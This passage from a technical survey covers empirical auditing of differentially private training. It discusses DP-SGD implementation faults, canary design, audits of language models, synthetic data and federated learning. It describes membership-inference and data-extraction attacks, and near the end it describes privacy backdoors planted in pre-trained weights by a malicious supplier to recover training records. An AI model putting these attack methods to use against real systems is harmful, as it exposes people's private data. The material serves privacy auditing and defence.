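**Reusing random keys.** JAX, Google's numerical computing library, generates random numbers from a key that the programmer supplies, and the same key always produces the same numbers. Until a correction in 2020, JAX's standard example of DP-SGD reused a key when adding noise to different groups of parameters. If two groups of equal size receive identical noise, an attacker can subtract one group's noisy gradient from the other's and cancel the noise completely.

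Nasr and colleagues cite the correction but do not credit an audit with the discovery. To test whether an audit could find such a fault, they created a similar one, in which the random seed could take only 100 values, so the program had only 100 possible noise vectors. Their full-access audit of a single step exposed it, but two methods based directly on the (ε, δ) definition did not. An end-to-end audit of the original example would have run the faulty code, but an audit using the usual score would probably have missed the fault, because that score is the final model's loss on the canary and does not compare the noise in different layers.

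**Shuffling the data.** The third fault is much more common, and many developers have known about it for years. The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently. This produces batches of varying size and requires random access to the whole dataset, both of which slow down training, so most programs shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches instead. Developers then often report the ε for Poisson sampling, assuming the difference is negligible.

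### How much shuffling matters

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed by calculation in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that the assumption is false. They considered one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with δ = 10⁻⁶ and a noise multiplier σ of 0.5. Under Poisson sampling, ε is below 1.96. Under shuffling, it is above 10.99, almost exactly the value for going through the data in a fixed order. With σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 under Poisson sampling and above 0.26 under shuffling.

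Batches of equal size leak information because the other records help reveal which batch contains the canary. If every batch has B records, and each ordinary record contributes −1 to the sum while the canary contributes +1, then a batch without the canary sums to −B. The batch with the canary sums to −B + 2, because the canary takes the place of one ordinary record. Under zero-out adjacency, a blank record replaces the canary and that batch sums to −B + 1. When the noise is small, the attacker can find this batch in either case, and then only needs to tell +2 from +1 to know whether it contains the canary or the blank record. Poisson sampling does not help the attacker in this way, because one record's presence does not affect which others enter the batch.

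(Poisson sampling is not better in every respect. For large enough values of ε, Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling has the smaller δ. Their examples show only that the Poisson figure can be far too low in settings that people use.)

*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by auditing 101 combinations of noise, batch size and training length from two papers on private image classifiers and language models. About two-thirds of them had a substantial gap between the reported and audited ε. In the worst case, a language model with a reported ε of 3.00 had an audited ε of 12.73. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the figures were almost the same, 6.24 and 6.39. The audits applied each combination to a stripped-down version of DP-SGD that adds up fixed numbers, as in the example above, rather than training the models, so the results describe the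 worst dataset the definition allows.

Attackers of different strength were compared on real training runs of a small image classifier, with a reported ε of 1 and batches of 100. All of the attackers saw every training step.

- The strongest controlled the gradient of every record, which amounts to auditing the stripped-down version, and reached an ε of 4.06.
- A weaker attacker inserted the canary's gradient and, in nearly every other batch, one gradient pointing the opposite way. This made the canary's batch stand out, and the audited ε was still about 3.5.
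- The weakest inserted only the canary's gradient. Her audited ε stayed below the reported value here and at every other setting in the comparison.

With batches of 1,000, even the attacker with the extra gradients reached only 0.96, just under the reported ε.

An end-to-end auditor has less access than the weakest of these three, so her audit would very probably have passed the faulty program. Some variants are even harder to catch. One forms the batches first and then shuffles only their order, so neighbouring records always stay together. In public GitHub code for non-private training, Annamalai and colleagues found 290 files that do this, against about 10,800 that shuffle first. In DP-SGD with a reported ε of 0.1, batching before shuffling raised the audited ε from 0.09 to 1.00, but only an attacker who controlled every gradient could detect it.

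Developers can avoid the problem by using the same sampling method in training as in their privacy accounting. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extends the calculated gap to training runs with several passes through the data and describes a way to do Poisson sampling on large datasets with many machines in parallel.

### Can an audit this weak find faults?

The shuffling case supports the survey's warning that a loose audit can pass a faulty system. An end-to-end audit always runs the faulty code, but it can only detect a fault that makes the final model leak more than the claimed ε. The error in Backpropagation Clipping was large enough to detect. The noise was 4,096 times too small, which left a worst-case record with practically no protection, yet the audited ε was only 2.79. That exceeded the claimed ε partly because the claim was so low. If the developers had claimed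 an ε of 3, the same attack would not have revealed the error. The step-by-step audit by Nasr and colleagues could detect much smaller errors in the noise.

Defenders of end-to-end audits can reply that a stronger audit may test a different program. The audit by Nasr and colleagues did not test how the code forms its batches. On a system that shuffles its data, it would have confirmed that the noise was correct but missed the fault in the sampling.

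This reply has limits, because a modified program can still contain the faulty part. Annamalai and colleagues changed gradients in their shuffling audits of real training runs but left the batching code alone, and they found the violation. An audit that replaces the faulty code misses the fault, as a gradient canary would have done in Backpropagation Clipping. An auditor looking for unknown bugs cannot tell in advance which parts are safe to replace. Running an end-to-end audit alongside one or more intrusive ones covers more possibilities than either approach alone, although a subtle sampling fault could still go undetected if every intrusive audit replaced the sampler.

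*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues for a middle course, grey-box auditing, because tests based only on inputs and outputs work poorly for modern DP algorithms, which chain many components together. It proposes a "privacy debugger" for use during software development. Developers can work this way because they have the source code, but a customer or regulator who can only submit data and receive a model has to rely on an end-to-end audit.

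## What does "black-box" mean in different settings?

The literature uses "black-box" for audits in which the auditor does not inspect the training program, but what the auditor can see varies. A regulator who receives a trained model has all its parameters, while a customer who pays to query it sees only its answers. In other settings, the output may be a single noisy count, a table of synthetic records or a new model every round. What an audit can find depends on that output and on how much of the input the auditor controls.

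### Simple mechanisms

Early audits tested small algorithms that release one noisy result. The Laplace mechanism adds random noise to a number such as a count. Report Noisy Max adds noise to several counts and releases only the name of the largest. The Sparse Vector Technique releases a string of yes-or-no answers. These mechanisms have no hidden steps, so Annamalai and colleagues treat audits of them as end-to-end by default. The auditor constructs both neighbouring datasets, runs the program many times on each and compares the outputs.

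Choosing the set of outputs S to compare is the hard part. Suppose a program counts patients and adds Laplace noise of scale 1. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so ε = 1. The true count is 10 in D and 11 in D′. If S contains all outputs above 10.5, the output falls in S in 30.3% of runs on D and 69.7% of runs on D′, and ln(0.697/0.303) is only 0.83. If S contains all outputs above 11, the rates are 18.4% and 50%, and the logarithm is 1, which matches ε.

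This choice can determine whether an audit detects a violation. If a bug makes the noise 17% too small, the true ε is 1.2. The first set then gives 0.97, which is consistent with the claim, while the second gives 1.2, which refutes it.

Ding and colleagues' tool StatDP (*Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy*, 2018) automates the search. It tries a list of neighbouring inputs and uses a first batch of runs to pick the set of outputs whose frequency differs most suspiciously between neighbours. It then runs the program again and tests, on the new outputs only, whether the difference is too large for the claimed ε. Using new outputs guards against lucky choices in the first batch, and Tramèr and colleagues discarded their preliminary models for the same reason.

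An auditor can try out candidate sets for Report Noisy Max with ten counts, because it has only ten possible outputs. A string of 20 yes-or-no answers has about a million possible values, far too many to test every set of them. DP-Sniper (2021) therefore trains a classifier to predict which dataset an output came from, and puts the outputs whose confidence is above a threshold into S. A standard result in statistics supports this method. At any given false positive rate, the best set contains the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios, and a good classifier's confidence rises with that ratio.

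Both tools look for one revealing set. *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting* (2025) instead estimates the whole trade-off curve, which gives the lowest false negative rate any attacker can reach at each false positive rate. It also offers a separate test of whether a mechanism violates a curve its developer claims.

Early tools of this kind needed millions of runs, which took little compute when each run only added noise to one number. When the output has many coordinates, a single run can be enough. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) audited the Gaussian mechanism, which adds Gaussian noise to a sum of vectors, as a step of DP-SGD does. The audit added √d random canary vectors to a sum with d coordinates. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each canary provides a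 separate test and barely affects the others.

A canary's score is the cosine of the angle between it and the output. For a random vector outside the sum, this cosine follows N(0, 1/d) almost exactly, where d is the number of coordinates, so the auditor doesn't have to run the mechanism without the canaries. With d at ten million and a proved ε of 3, the estimates averaged 3.00 over 50 simulations, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

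Access to the source code would add little to such an audit, though it could help the auditor choose revealing inputs or find a fault in the noise generator that shows up too rarely to detect by sampling.

### Weights, scores and labels

DP-SGD has a far larger output, and developers release different amounts of it. Some publish the model's weights (its parameters), so anyone can run the model, inspect it or train it further. Others keep the weights on their own servers and return scores, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer. To reveal less, some return only the most probable answer, called the label.

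By the post-processing rule, the proved ε covers all these cases, because anyone with the weights can compute the scores, and anyone with the scores can read off the label. For the same reason, a lower bound on ε from an audit that uses only labels also holds for attackers with scores or weights, but a bound from an audit that uses scores or weights may not hold for attackers with less access.

In most audits of DP-SGD that are called "black-box", the auditor receives the model's weights. Andrew and colleagues list four earlier methods in which the auditor controls the training data and receives the final model. Such audits usually then compute only the model's loss on each canary, which can be done from its scores. Their results therefore also apply to a customer who sees only scores, but may understate the leakage to someone who can use the weights in other ways. When Andrew and colleagues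 audited a trained model, they measured the angle between the canary and the final parameters, which a customer who sees only scores could not do.

An attacker who sees only the predicted labels loses much of the usual signal. Suppose the canary is a blank image with the label "cat". A model trained with it might give "cat" a probability of 12%, and a model trained without it 8%. The losses are 2.12 and 2.53, which an attacker can tell apart over many runs. But if both models give "dog" the highest probability, they output the same label. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) cites two 2021 papers showing that membership inference from labels alone still works on ordinary, non-private classifiers. A label-only attack can make many small changes to an input and record when the label flips. Training examples usually keep their labels under larger changes than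 other examples do.

Full access to training adds the intermediate models and, in some audits, gradient canaries. At a proved ε of 4, *UniAud* (2025) reports an audited ε of about 1.3 for earlier black-box audits and about 2.2 for white-box audits. The white-box figure is well below the 3.40 that Nasr and colleagues reached with their step-by-step audit, so "white-box" also covers audits of very different strength.

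### Language models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores each possible next token with a log-probability. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) define black-box access as access to these log-probabilities from the final model, without its weights. They regard this as the access that ordinary users have to leading models, and cite work that recovered log-probabilities from services that don't output them directly.

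Panda and colleagues started from conflicting evidence about memorisation. Developers who planted canaries in language models reported very little of it, while researchers who attacked similar models extracted real training text. Panda and colleagues attribute this conflict to the canaries, which were random tokens, whereas the attackers looked for whatever text was easiest to extract.

In their experiments, a canary is a text prefix followed by one secret token. The table compares five ways of choosing the secret token. The first column of results shows how often the attack detected canaries in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, after training without DP. The second shows the audited ε for a small version of GPT-2 trained with a proved ε of 4, averaged over four training set-ups.

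| Secret token | Detected at 1% false positives, without DP | Audited ε at 95% confidence, with DP |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2% | 0.09 |
| Least likely continuation according to the model | 7.2% | 0.23 |
| Rare in the training data | 15.0% | 0.49 |
| Part of a rare pair of tokens | 19.2% | 0.54 |
| New to the vocabulary | 49.6% | 0.97 |

New tokens work well in canaries because a language model stores a separate row of parameters for each token and updates it strongly only when that token appears. If the canary is the only text containing the token, its row records whether the canary was present.

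This design complicates the claim that the audit is end-to-end. An outsider who can only submit text cannot extend the vocabulary, and a developer who extends it changes the model. Panda and colleagues reply that the DP guarantee holds for any starting parameters, an argument that also supports fixing θ₀. They add that many published models already contain unused tokens, which the auditor can use without changing the model. Canaries made from rare pairs need no new tokens and did better in one of the four set-ups, reaching 1.29.

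We can't tell from these numbers how close the leakage comes to the proved ε of 4, because the attacker made 100 guesses about which canaries were in the data, and getting them all right would have demonstrated an ε of only 2.99 at 99% confidence. Training also favoured the attack, because the model saw each canary about 100 times. When Panda and colleagues cut training so that the model saw each canary about once, at the same proved ε, the audited ε fell to zero. It also fell to zero when the training objective covered the whole text instead of only the secret, as it does in pretraining.

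#### VaultGemma

In 2025 Google published the weights of VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (2025), by the VaultGemma Team, reports a proved ε of at most 2.0 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Documents that recur in the training data have weaker protection, because the developers count each resulting sequence as a separate record. They sampled some documents up to seven times, and by the general rule for groups of records, seven copies multiply the bound on ε by seven, to 14.

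The VaultGemma Team tested for memorisation by taking about a million samples of training text, giving the model the first 50 tokens of each and comparing its continuation with the next 50. They counted a continuation as memorised if it matched exactly or was within an edit distance of 10%. They detected memorisation in every earlier Gemma model trained without DP, but none in VaultGemma.

If the samples were independent, finding no matches in a million samples puts the match rate below about three in a million at 95% confidence. This is good evidence against this kind of copying but much weaker evidence against membership inference, because training on a text can measurably raise the probability the model assigns to it long before the model can reproduce it. The test also used only generated text, although anyone can download the weights.

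The VaultGemma report gives no audited ε, and the usual kind of audit might have found little. A rough estimate from the batch size, number of steps and dataset size is that each sequence was used in training about four times. In experiments by Panda and colleagues with a proved ε of 4, canaries that appeared in training about ten times gave an audited ε of 0.91 when those appearances were spread over 100 steps, but only 0.43 when they were spread over 1,000. VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps and had a lower proved ε.

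#### Auditing after training has finished

A canary has to be in the data before training starts. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes most audits impractical for an existing model, because the developer would have to retrain it. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) proposes using random strings that are already in the data, such as cryptographic hashes, SSH keys (which identify computers and users to each other) and shortened web links.

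The auditor generates more strings in the same format and tests whether the model gives the real one a higher probability. Since the strings are random, any of the alternatives was equally likely to be in the data, so a model that had never seen the real string would not systematically favour it. The auditor controls none of the training data but must know some of the identifiers in it.

### Synthetic data

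Some organisations keep their model private and publish only its output. A hospital, for example, might fit a generative model to its patient records and release artificial records drawn from it. Papers disagree about what to call an attacker who sees only these records. *Synth-MIA* (2025) uses "no-box" and notes that others call the same attacker "black-box". Another paper it cites calls the attacker "no-box" if they don't know which generative model produced the records and "black-box" if they do.

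Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, audited tabular data generators against attackers with several levels of access. Their black-box attacker sees generated records, and their white-box attacker sees the fitted generator. Stronger attackers can also manipulate training or choose the worst possible dataset. They note that even if a hospital never releases its generator, attackers could get it through a data breach or from an app that runs it on a phone.

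Even the weakest of these attackers exposed a serious fault. Many generators need metadata such as the range of each column, and some programs read it from the private records without adding noise. If every patient is under 90 and the canary is 115, the program may set the maximum age to 115 and generate patients older than 100. Any such patient reveals the canary, even if the program adds DP noise elsewhere. In four implementations, attackers who saw only generated records achieved an AUC of at least 0.95. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with the canary scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing.)

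An auditor can also try to infer part of a record. In the audit by Houssiau and colleagues (2022), the attacker knows all but one attribute of a canary and uses the synthetic table to guess the missing one. Annamalai and colleagues point out that such results are harder to interpret because an attacker can often guess one attribute from the others without learning anything about that person's record.

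#### Generated text

*The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on synthetic text from language models that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further) on private data. It reports better results with a bigram model than with the obvious attack, which is to search for passages that resemble the canary. The bigram model counts how often each token follows another in the synthetic text and uses the counts to estimate the canary's probability. The canary evidently affects the text in ways that similarity between whole passages doesn't capture.

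*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bigram model with a full language model. Its audit has four steps.

1. Fine-tune Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, on the Enron emails plus 3,000 canaries, with ten copies of each. Keep another 3,000 canaries out of the data for comparison.
2. Generate 100,000 synthetic emails from the result.
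3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of Gemma 3 on these emails. This is the attack model.
4. Score each canary by how much more probable it is under the attack model than under the original Gemma 3.

The attack model combines many changes in wording that are too small to detect in any single email. Because the same score works on the model from the first step, Mitchell and colleagues could compare releasing the model with releasing only its text. For every type of canary, the attack on the text was much weaker than the attack on the model. It was still much stronger than the bigram attack, and could reconstruct the endings of some canaries. In this experiment, publishing only generated text therefore protected the data substantially but not completely.

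The protection may be smaller for larger releases, because every additional email is another sample from the model. Mitchell and colleagues kept the number of emails at 100,000, so their results don't show how leakage grows with release size. Their main experiments used no DP, and each canary appeared ten times. The μ they report therefore measures how detectable a group of ten identical records is, and can't serve as an audited value for a single record.

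The two papers also differ on what makes a good canary. Meeus and colleagues combined the opening of a real text with a generated ending, since a canary too unlike the data may leave no trace in what the model writes. Mitchell and colleagues generated canaries with the same model they later fine-tuned, using a high temperature, which makes improbable words more likely. The strangest of these canaries were the easiest to detect, even from the synthetic emails alone, while strings of random tokens worked worst.

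### Private prediction

A developer can also train models without DP and add noise only to their answers. PATE, the voting method mentioned earlier, works this way. For each question, it counts the models' votes for each label, adds Gaussian noise to every count and releases the label with the highest noisy count.

The basic privacy analysis makes the same kind of assumption as the proof for DP-SGD. It treats all the noisy counts as public, although the system releases only the winning label. A refined analysis partly corrects for this when most of the models agree, but Chadha and colleagues found that its bound was still loose. For a given set of votes, they calculated the exact probability that each label wins and used it to calculate the exact privacy loss, which was clearly lower than the bound. But their calculation covers only the votes they tested, and extending it to all possible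 votes appears intractable.

Measuring leakage from a single answer takes many trials. Suppose 200 models split evenly between two labels and the noise has a standard deviation of 40. If the canary changes one model's vote, the probability that its new label wins rises from 50% to 51.4%. Measuring that difference to within 1% of its size takes tens of millions of trials. Chadha and colleagues needed about 100 million trials per question and could not retrain 200 models for each one. For PATE, they trained a limited number of models, estimated how often one votes for each label, and simulated the rest. This made the audit feasible, but the survey doesn't count it as end-to-end because it no longer runs the full program.

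The experiments varied both what the attacker planted and which queries the attacker made. An attacker who could repeat the same revealing query many times learned far more than one limited to ordinary queries. With ordinary queries, PATE leaked a negligible amount even when the attacker had planted a mislabelled example.

Leakage was much higher for PromptPATE than for PATE. In PromptPATE, each "model" is the same language model with a different private example in its prompt, so a planted example controls one vote completely. In PATE, it is one of many examples in a random part of the data and often fails to change the vote. With repeated questions, the audit of PromptPATE came close to the exact calculation.

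A service could block the repeated-question attack by storing its first answer and returning it every time. An attacker with full access would see the individual votes, or at least the noisy counts. (Chadha and colleagues plot their results as ε for readability, but warn that the conversion they use isn't valid for lower bounds. Their formal results use Rényi DP, a version of the definition whose losses add up exactly over many questions.)

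### Federated learning

Federated learning often exposes the intermediate models. The server sends the current model to a new group of participants in each round, so an attacker who controls several devices can collect many of these models without breaking into anything. An audit that uses them can still be end-to-end, because they are part of what the system releases.

The attacker normally can't see any other participant's update. Many systems use secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. Auditors also make different assumptions about how much a dishonest participant can do.

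#### An attacker who controls her own data

*CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) assumes that the participant's software is secure, so she can choose her training data but can't alter the update computed from it. She uses public data to imitate the other participants and designs an input whose gradient is perpendicular to theirs. She then looks for her own update in the noisy sum of updates.

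In a simple test with one image per participant, this worked almost perfectly. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.478, slightly above the 0.423 that the privacy noise alone would produce. With realistic participants, the audited ε for a single round was between a fifth and a quarter of the theoretical value. Over a whole training run on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the total audited ε was about 6, compared with a proven ε of 50.

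Maddock and colleagues' audit is less realistic than the attacker it describes. They pause training at intervals and run 100 mock rounds with the model frozen, half with the canary, to get enough trials. They then use an accounting program to combine the single-round results into a total. Andrew and colleagues object that this accounting assumes the server samples participants independently in every round, which real systems can't do because they depend on which devices are available.

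#### An attacker who controls her own update

Andrew and colleagues assume that a dishonest participant can send any update. They added 1,000 artificial participants, each with its own random update, to a single training run with 341,000 real ones. The model learned to predict the next word in posts from the website Stack Overflow. The audit reduced its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

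They scored the canaries once with every round visible and once with only the final model. The table gives their estimates of ε, along with more conservative lower bounds at 95% confidence. The lower bounds could not exceed 6.24 in this experiment.

| Proved ε | Every round: estimate | Every round: lower bound | Final model: estimate | Final model: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 382 | 6.24 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
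| 100 | 89.4 | 5.05 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 2.69 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The estimates come from fitting bell curves to the scores, and Andrew and colleagues stress that they are not formal bounds. The estimate of 382 in the first row exceeds the proved ε of 300 because of the fitted tails, so it isn't evidence of a bug.

A rough calculation explains the large drop in the second row. Each participant took part in only one of 2,048 rounds. At a proved ε of 100, a canary's update is about ten standard deviations above the noise in its own round. If the noise from all rounds adds up in the final model, its standard deviation is √2,048 ≈ 45 times larger, and the canary is only 0.22 standard deviations above it. That corresponds to an ε of about 0.95, not far from the estimate of 1.18.

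This calculation assumes that later training doesn't amplify earlier contributions to the model. That is plausible for a random update, but a more carefully designed one might be amplified. The low estimates for the final model therefore show that this attack fails, but a better one might still succeed.

In the last row, even the attacker who saw every round got an estimate far below the proved ε. The proof assumes that the attacker knows which round the canary took part in, but Andrew and colleagues used the highest score over all rounds. At this noise level, the canary scores about 4.3 standard deviations in its own round, while the highest of 2,048 scores from pure noise is about 3.4. So the gap in this row comes partly from the attack.

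Some federated systems hide the intermediate models. A company may run the federated algorithm on data it has already collected, to protect each user's whole contribution, and publish only the final model. Participants may also train inside secure hardware that hides the model from the device's owner, an arrangement that Andrew and colleagues expect to become more common.

The table compares what black-box access usually means in each setting.

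| Setting | Auditor controls | Attacker sees | Fuller access would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mechanism | The whole dataset | The noisy result | Source code |
| Published weights | Planted records | All final parameters | Intermediate models |
| Scores | Planted records | Probabilities of answers | Final parameters |
| Labels | Planted records | The top answer | Probabilities of answers |
| Language model already trained | None of the training data | Log-probabilities | Planted canaries |
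| Synthetic data | Planted records | Generated records | The fitted generator |
| Private prediction | A planted record, sometimes the questions | Noisy winning labels | Vote counts |
| Federated learning | One participant's data or update | The model or noisy sum in each round | Other participants' updates |

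## How close do audits of the final model come to the proved bound?

An auditor who plants an ordinary example and sees only the final model cannot choose the example's gradient, and later training steps can obscure its effect. Until 2023, audits of this kind fell far short of the proved ε. Since 2024 a few have come close, but only when training uses all the data at every step and starts from favourable parameters.

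### The first canaries designed for DP-SGD

A conventional poisoned example moves the model in an arbitrary direction, and attackers make it effective by giving it a very large gradient. Clipping removes that advantage. In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues therefore designed ClipBKD, a canary that moves the model in a direction in which it would otherwise hardly vary, so that even a small change is detectable.

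1. Find the direction in which the training inputs vary least, using a singular value decomposition, and create an input that points in that direction.
2. Give it the label that an already trained model considers least likely, which makes its gradient long.
3. Replace k ordinary records with k copies of this example.
4. After training, check how much more strongly the model predicts the planted label for the canary than for a blank input.

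Using several copies strengthens the signal but lowers the largest ε the audit can demonstrate. Under the general rule for groups of records, the auditor must divide the measured ε by the number of copies, k. With 500 models of each kind and 99% confidence, even a perfect attack could demonstrate an ε of only 4.54 with one copy and about 1.1 with four.

Audits by Jagielski and colleagues came within about a factor of ten of the proved ε, roughly ten times closer than earlier attacks. Better proofs had already cut the bound for DP-SGD by a factor of more than 1,000 from the simplest analysis, and the audits ruled out another improvement of that size.

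The audited values were still low. In 2026, Dorseuil and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with a two-layer network and small pictures of clothing, and obtained values of 0.69 at a proved ε of 4 and 0.94 at 8. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) compared ClipBKD with a second attack on small two-class datasets. Each attack did better on one dataset, but both were weaker against DP-SGD than against other private learning algorithms. At high proved ε, they needed four or eight altered records for a detectable change. Before 2024, the best audited values at a proved ε of 8 were about 2 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the 1.6 that Nasr and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10.

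### Starting from a pre-trained model

Jagielski and colleagues started all their models from the same randomly drawn parameters to remove one source of variation between runs. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also started all their models from the same parameters, but chose them deliberately. The proof holds for any initial parameters, so they looked for ones at which ordinary examples have small gradients and the canary stands out.

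A simplified case shows why this should work. The MNIST experiments trained for 100 steps with every record in every batch. A proved ε of 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 2, which requires a noise multiplier σ of 5. Suppose that the ordinary gradients are zero and that the canary's gradient keeps its full length C and the same direction throughout. The canary's contributions then add up to 100C in the final parameters (before scaling by the learning rate), while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of √100 · 5C = 50C. Models with and without the canary are therefore two standard deviations apart, the maximum that μ = 2 allows. Hiding the intermediate models doesn't weaken the audit here, because the final model already contains the sum that the auditor would have computed from them.

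In real training, the ordinary gradients are not zero. They depend on the current parameters, which the noise shifts differently in each run, so they also vary between runs and can push the model back towards where it would have been without the canary. Annamalai and De Cristofaro reduced this effect by pre-training. Their audit had four steps.

1. Split the training data in half and train a small convolutional network on one half without any privacy protection. For CIFAR-10, first train it on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with more categories.
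2. Use the resulting parameters as the starting point for every model in the audit.
3. Train 100 models with DP-SGD on the other half of the data, and 100 more on the same half plus a blank image.
4. Measure each final model's loss on the blank image, and turn the error rates into an audited ε with the Gaussian conversion.

The initial parameters they call "worst-case" are just those of a well-trained model. A developer could unintentionally create the same conditions by pre-training on public data that resemble the private data.

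The table compares this starting point with an ordinary random one, which is also the same for all models. Each figure is the average of five audits at 95% confidence.

| Dataset and starting point | Proved ε = 1 | Proved ε = 2 | Proved ε = 4 | Proved ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 3.41 |
| MNIST, pre-trained | 0.08 | 0.54 | 1.89 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
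| CIFAR-10, pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 4.96 |

Pre-training made a large difference at the higher values of ε, and a further experiment supports the explanation. When Annamalai and De Cristofaro increased pre-training on MNIST from zero to five passes through the data, the average length of the clipped gradients at the first private step fell from 1.00 to 0.51, and the audited ε rose from 3.41 to 6.48.

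Much of the remaining gap comes from using only 100 models of each kind, which makes the confidence bounds on the error rates wide. Even if the final model leaked exactly as much as the proof allows and the attack were perfect, an auditor who fixed her threshold halfway between the two groups of scores would, by a rough calculation, typically get an audited ε of about 6.3 at a proved ε of 10, about 1.6 at 4, and zero at 1 or 2. Choosing the best threshold afterwards, as Annamalai and De Cristofaro did, raises these figures somewhat. Their MNIST results follow this pattern closely, so they are compatible with a final model that leaks nearly the full proved amount. The CIFAR-10 results fall further below it, which suggests that the attack missed some of the leakage or that the model leaked less.

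Annamalai and De Cristofaro also point to the highest of their five audits, which reached 8.28 on MNIST and 6.70 on CIFAR-10. The highest of five results is partly due to chance, so the averages are more reliable.

#### Dataset size and clipping norm

Audited values were higher on smaller datasets, as expected from the simplified case, because fewer ordinary gradients obscure the canary's. At a proved ε of 10, the audited ε on CIFAR-10 rose from 4.96 with 25,000 records to 6.95 with 1,000 and 7.01 with 100. On MNIST it rose less, from 6.48 with 30,000 records to 7.21 with 1,000 and 7.41 with 100. A result from a 1,000-record sample may therefore overstate how well the same attack would do against a model trained on the full data.

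The clipping norm C matters because the noise grows in proportion to it. An auditor who inserts gradients directly can scale her canary up to length C, but she can't scale the gradient of a real image. If that gradient is shorter than C, the canary has less influence than the proof allows for one record.

*Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2024) found that, in audits using the canary's own loss, the audited ε fell from 5.90 to zero when the clipping norm C rose from 0.1 to 10, at a proved ε of 10. Annamalai and De Cristofaro saw the same tendency and suggest that a tighter bound for the final model might be provable when C is large. Developers would gain little from such a bound, because a large C also adds noise that harms the model. At a proved ε of 1, raising C from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on MNIST from 97.2%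 to 85.6%.

### Training only the last layer

Developers often take a network trained on public images, freeze all but its last layer, and train that layer on private data. The private training is then a logistic regression on fixed features. Annamalai and De Cristofaro audited this setup with a large Wide ResNet, using a ClipBKD canary and 1,000 models per audit.

They report two different sets of figures for the same experiment at a proved ε of 10. The introduction gives an audited ε of 8.30 with a pre-trained last layer and 7.69 with a random one, while the results section gives 9.33 and 9.19. The second set is probably right, because Dorseuil and colleagues obtained 9.14 when they repeated the experiment with the original method. They obtained only 8.06 after correcting for the choice of threshold, but even that is within 30% of the proved ε and so nearly tight by Modi and colleagues'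 standard. The results for whole networks on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 halves do not meet that standard.

The starting point mattered little in this experiment, presumably because frozen features already make the ordinary examples easy to fit. Accuracy was also realistic, at over 91%, compared with only about 54% for the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks.

A malicious supplier can go further and tamper with the pre-trained network itself, as Feng and Tramèr (2024) describe in *Privacy Backdoors*. The attacker sets the weights of one unit so that it responds to very few inputs. When such an input appears in training, the update writes it into the unit's weights and switches the unit off, which protects the stored input from later updates. The attacker can then recover the input from the finished model.

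The same idea gives a strong membership test against DP-SGD. The worst case in the proof is a parameter that changes only if the target record is present, and tampering with the pre-trained model can create one. Feng and Tramèr report leakage from the final model that nearly matches the proved bound. They conclude that developers who do not trust the source of their pre-trained model cannot safely accept a large proved ε on the assumption that real leakage will be much smaller. This conclusion applies to hostile suppliers, since an honest supplier's model would not contain such a parameter.

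### Fitting the query instead of the canary

In most audits, the auditor plants an image and then measures the model's loss on that same image. Under the post-processing rule, she may instead query the model on a different image.

Yoon and colleagues start with a copy of the canary, keep its label and adjust its pixels by gradient descent to find an image on which models trained with the canary have a low loss and models trained without it have a high loss. Their first version maximised the average difference in loss, but this mostly widened the gap between models that were already easy to distinguish. The second version leaves out a model once its loss is far enough below the average for models trained without the canary, so that the optimisation is focused on the cases that still overlap.

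With a proved ε of 10, 256 models per audit and an ordinary starting point, the second version raised the audited ε from 4.11 to 6.68 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 4.10 on CIFAR-10. When the canary was an ordinary training image, it gave 4.33 on MNIST, while the usual score detected nothing. These audits need the final model's weights to compute the pixel changes. For an attacker who sees only the model's outputs, Yoon and colleagues trained imitation models on those outputs and fitted the query to the imitations, which gave 4.51 on MNIST. When they combined the fitted query with a pre-trained starting point and access to the weights, they got 9.9 on MNIST and 9.93 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that hiding the intermediate models does not improve privacy for general neural networks.

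The last two figures are too high to be credible. Each is the average of ten lower bounds, and a valid lower bound from 256 models should usually fall well below the true value. Dorseuil and colleagues simulated a perfect attack on a mechanism with μ = 2, equivalent to ε = 10 here, with 100 runs of each kind. Even when they chose the best threshold afterwards, fewer than 2% of the audits exceeded the true value. By the same rough calculation as before, 256 models should give an audited ε of about 7.

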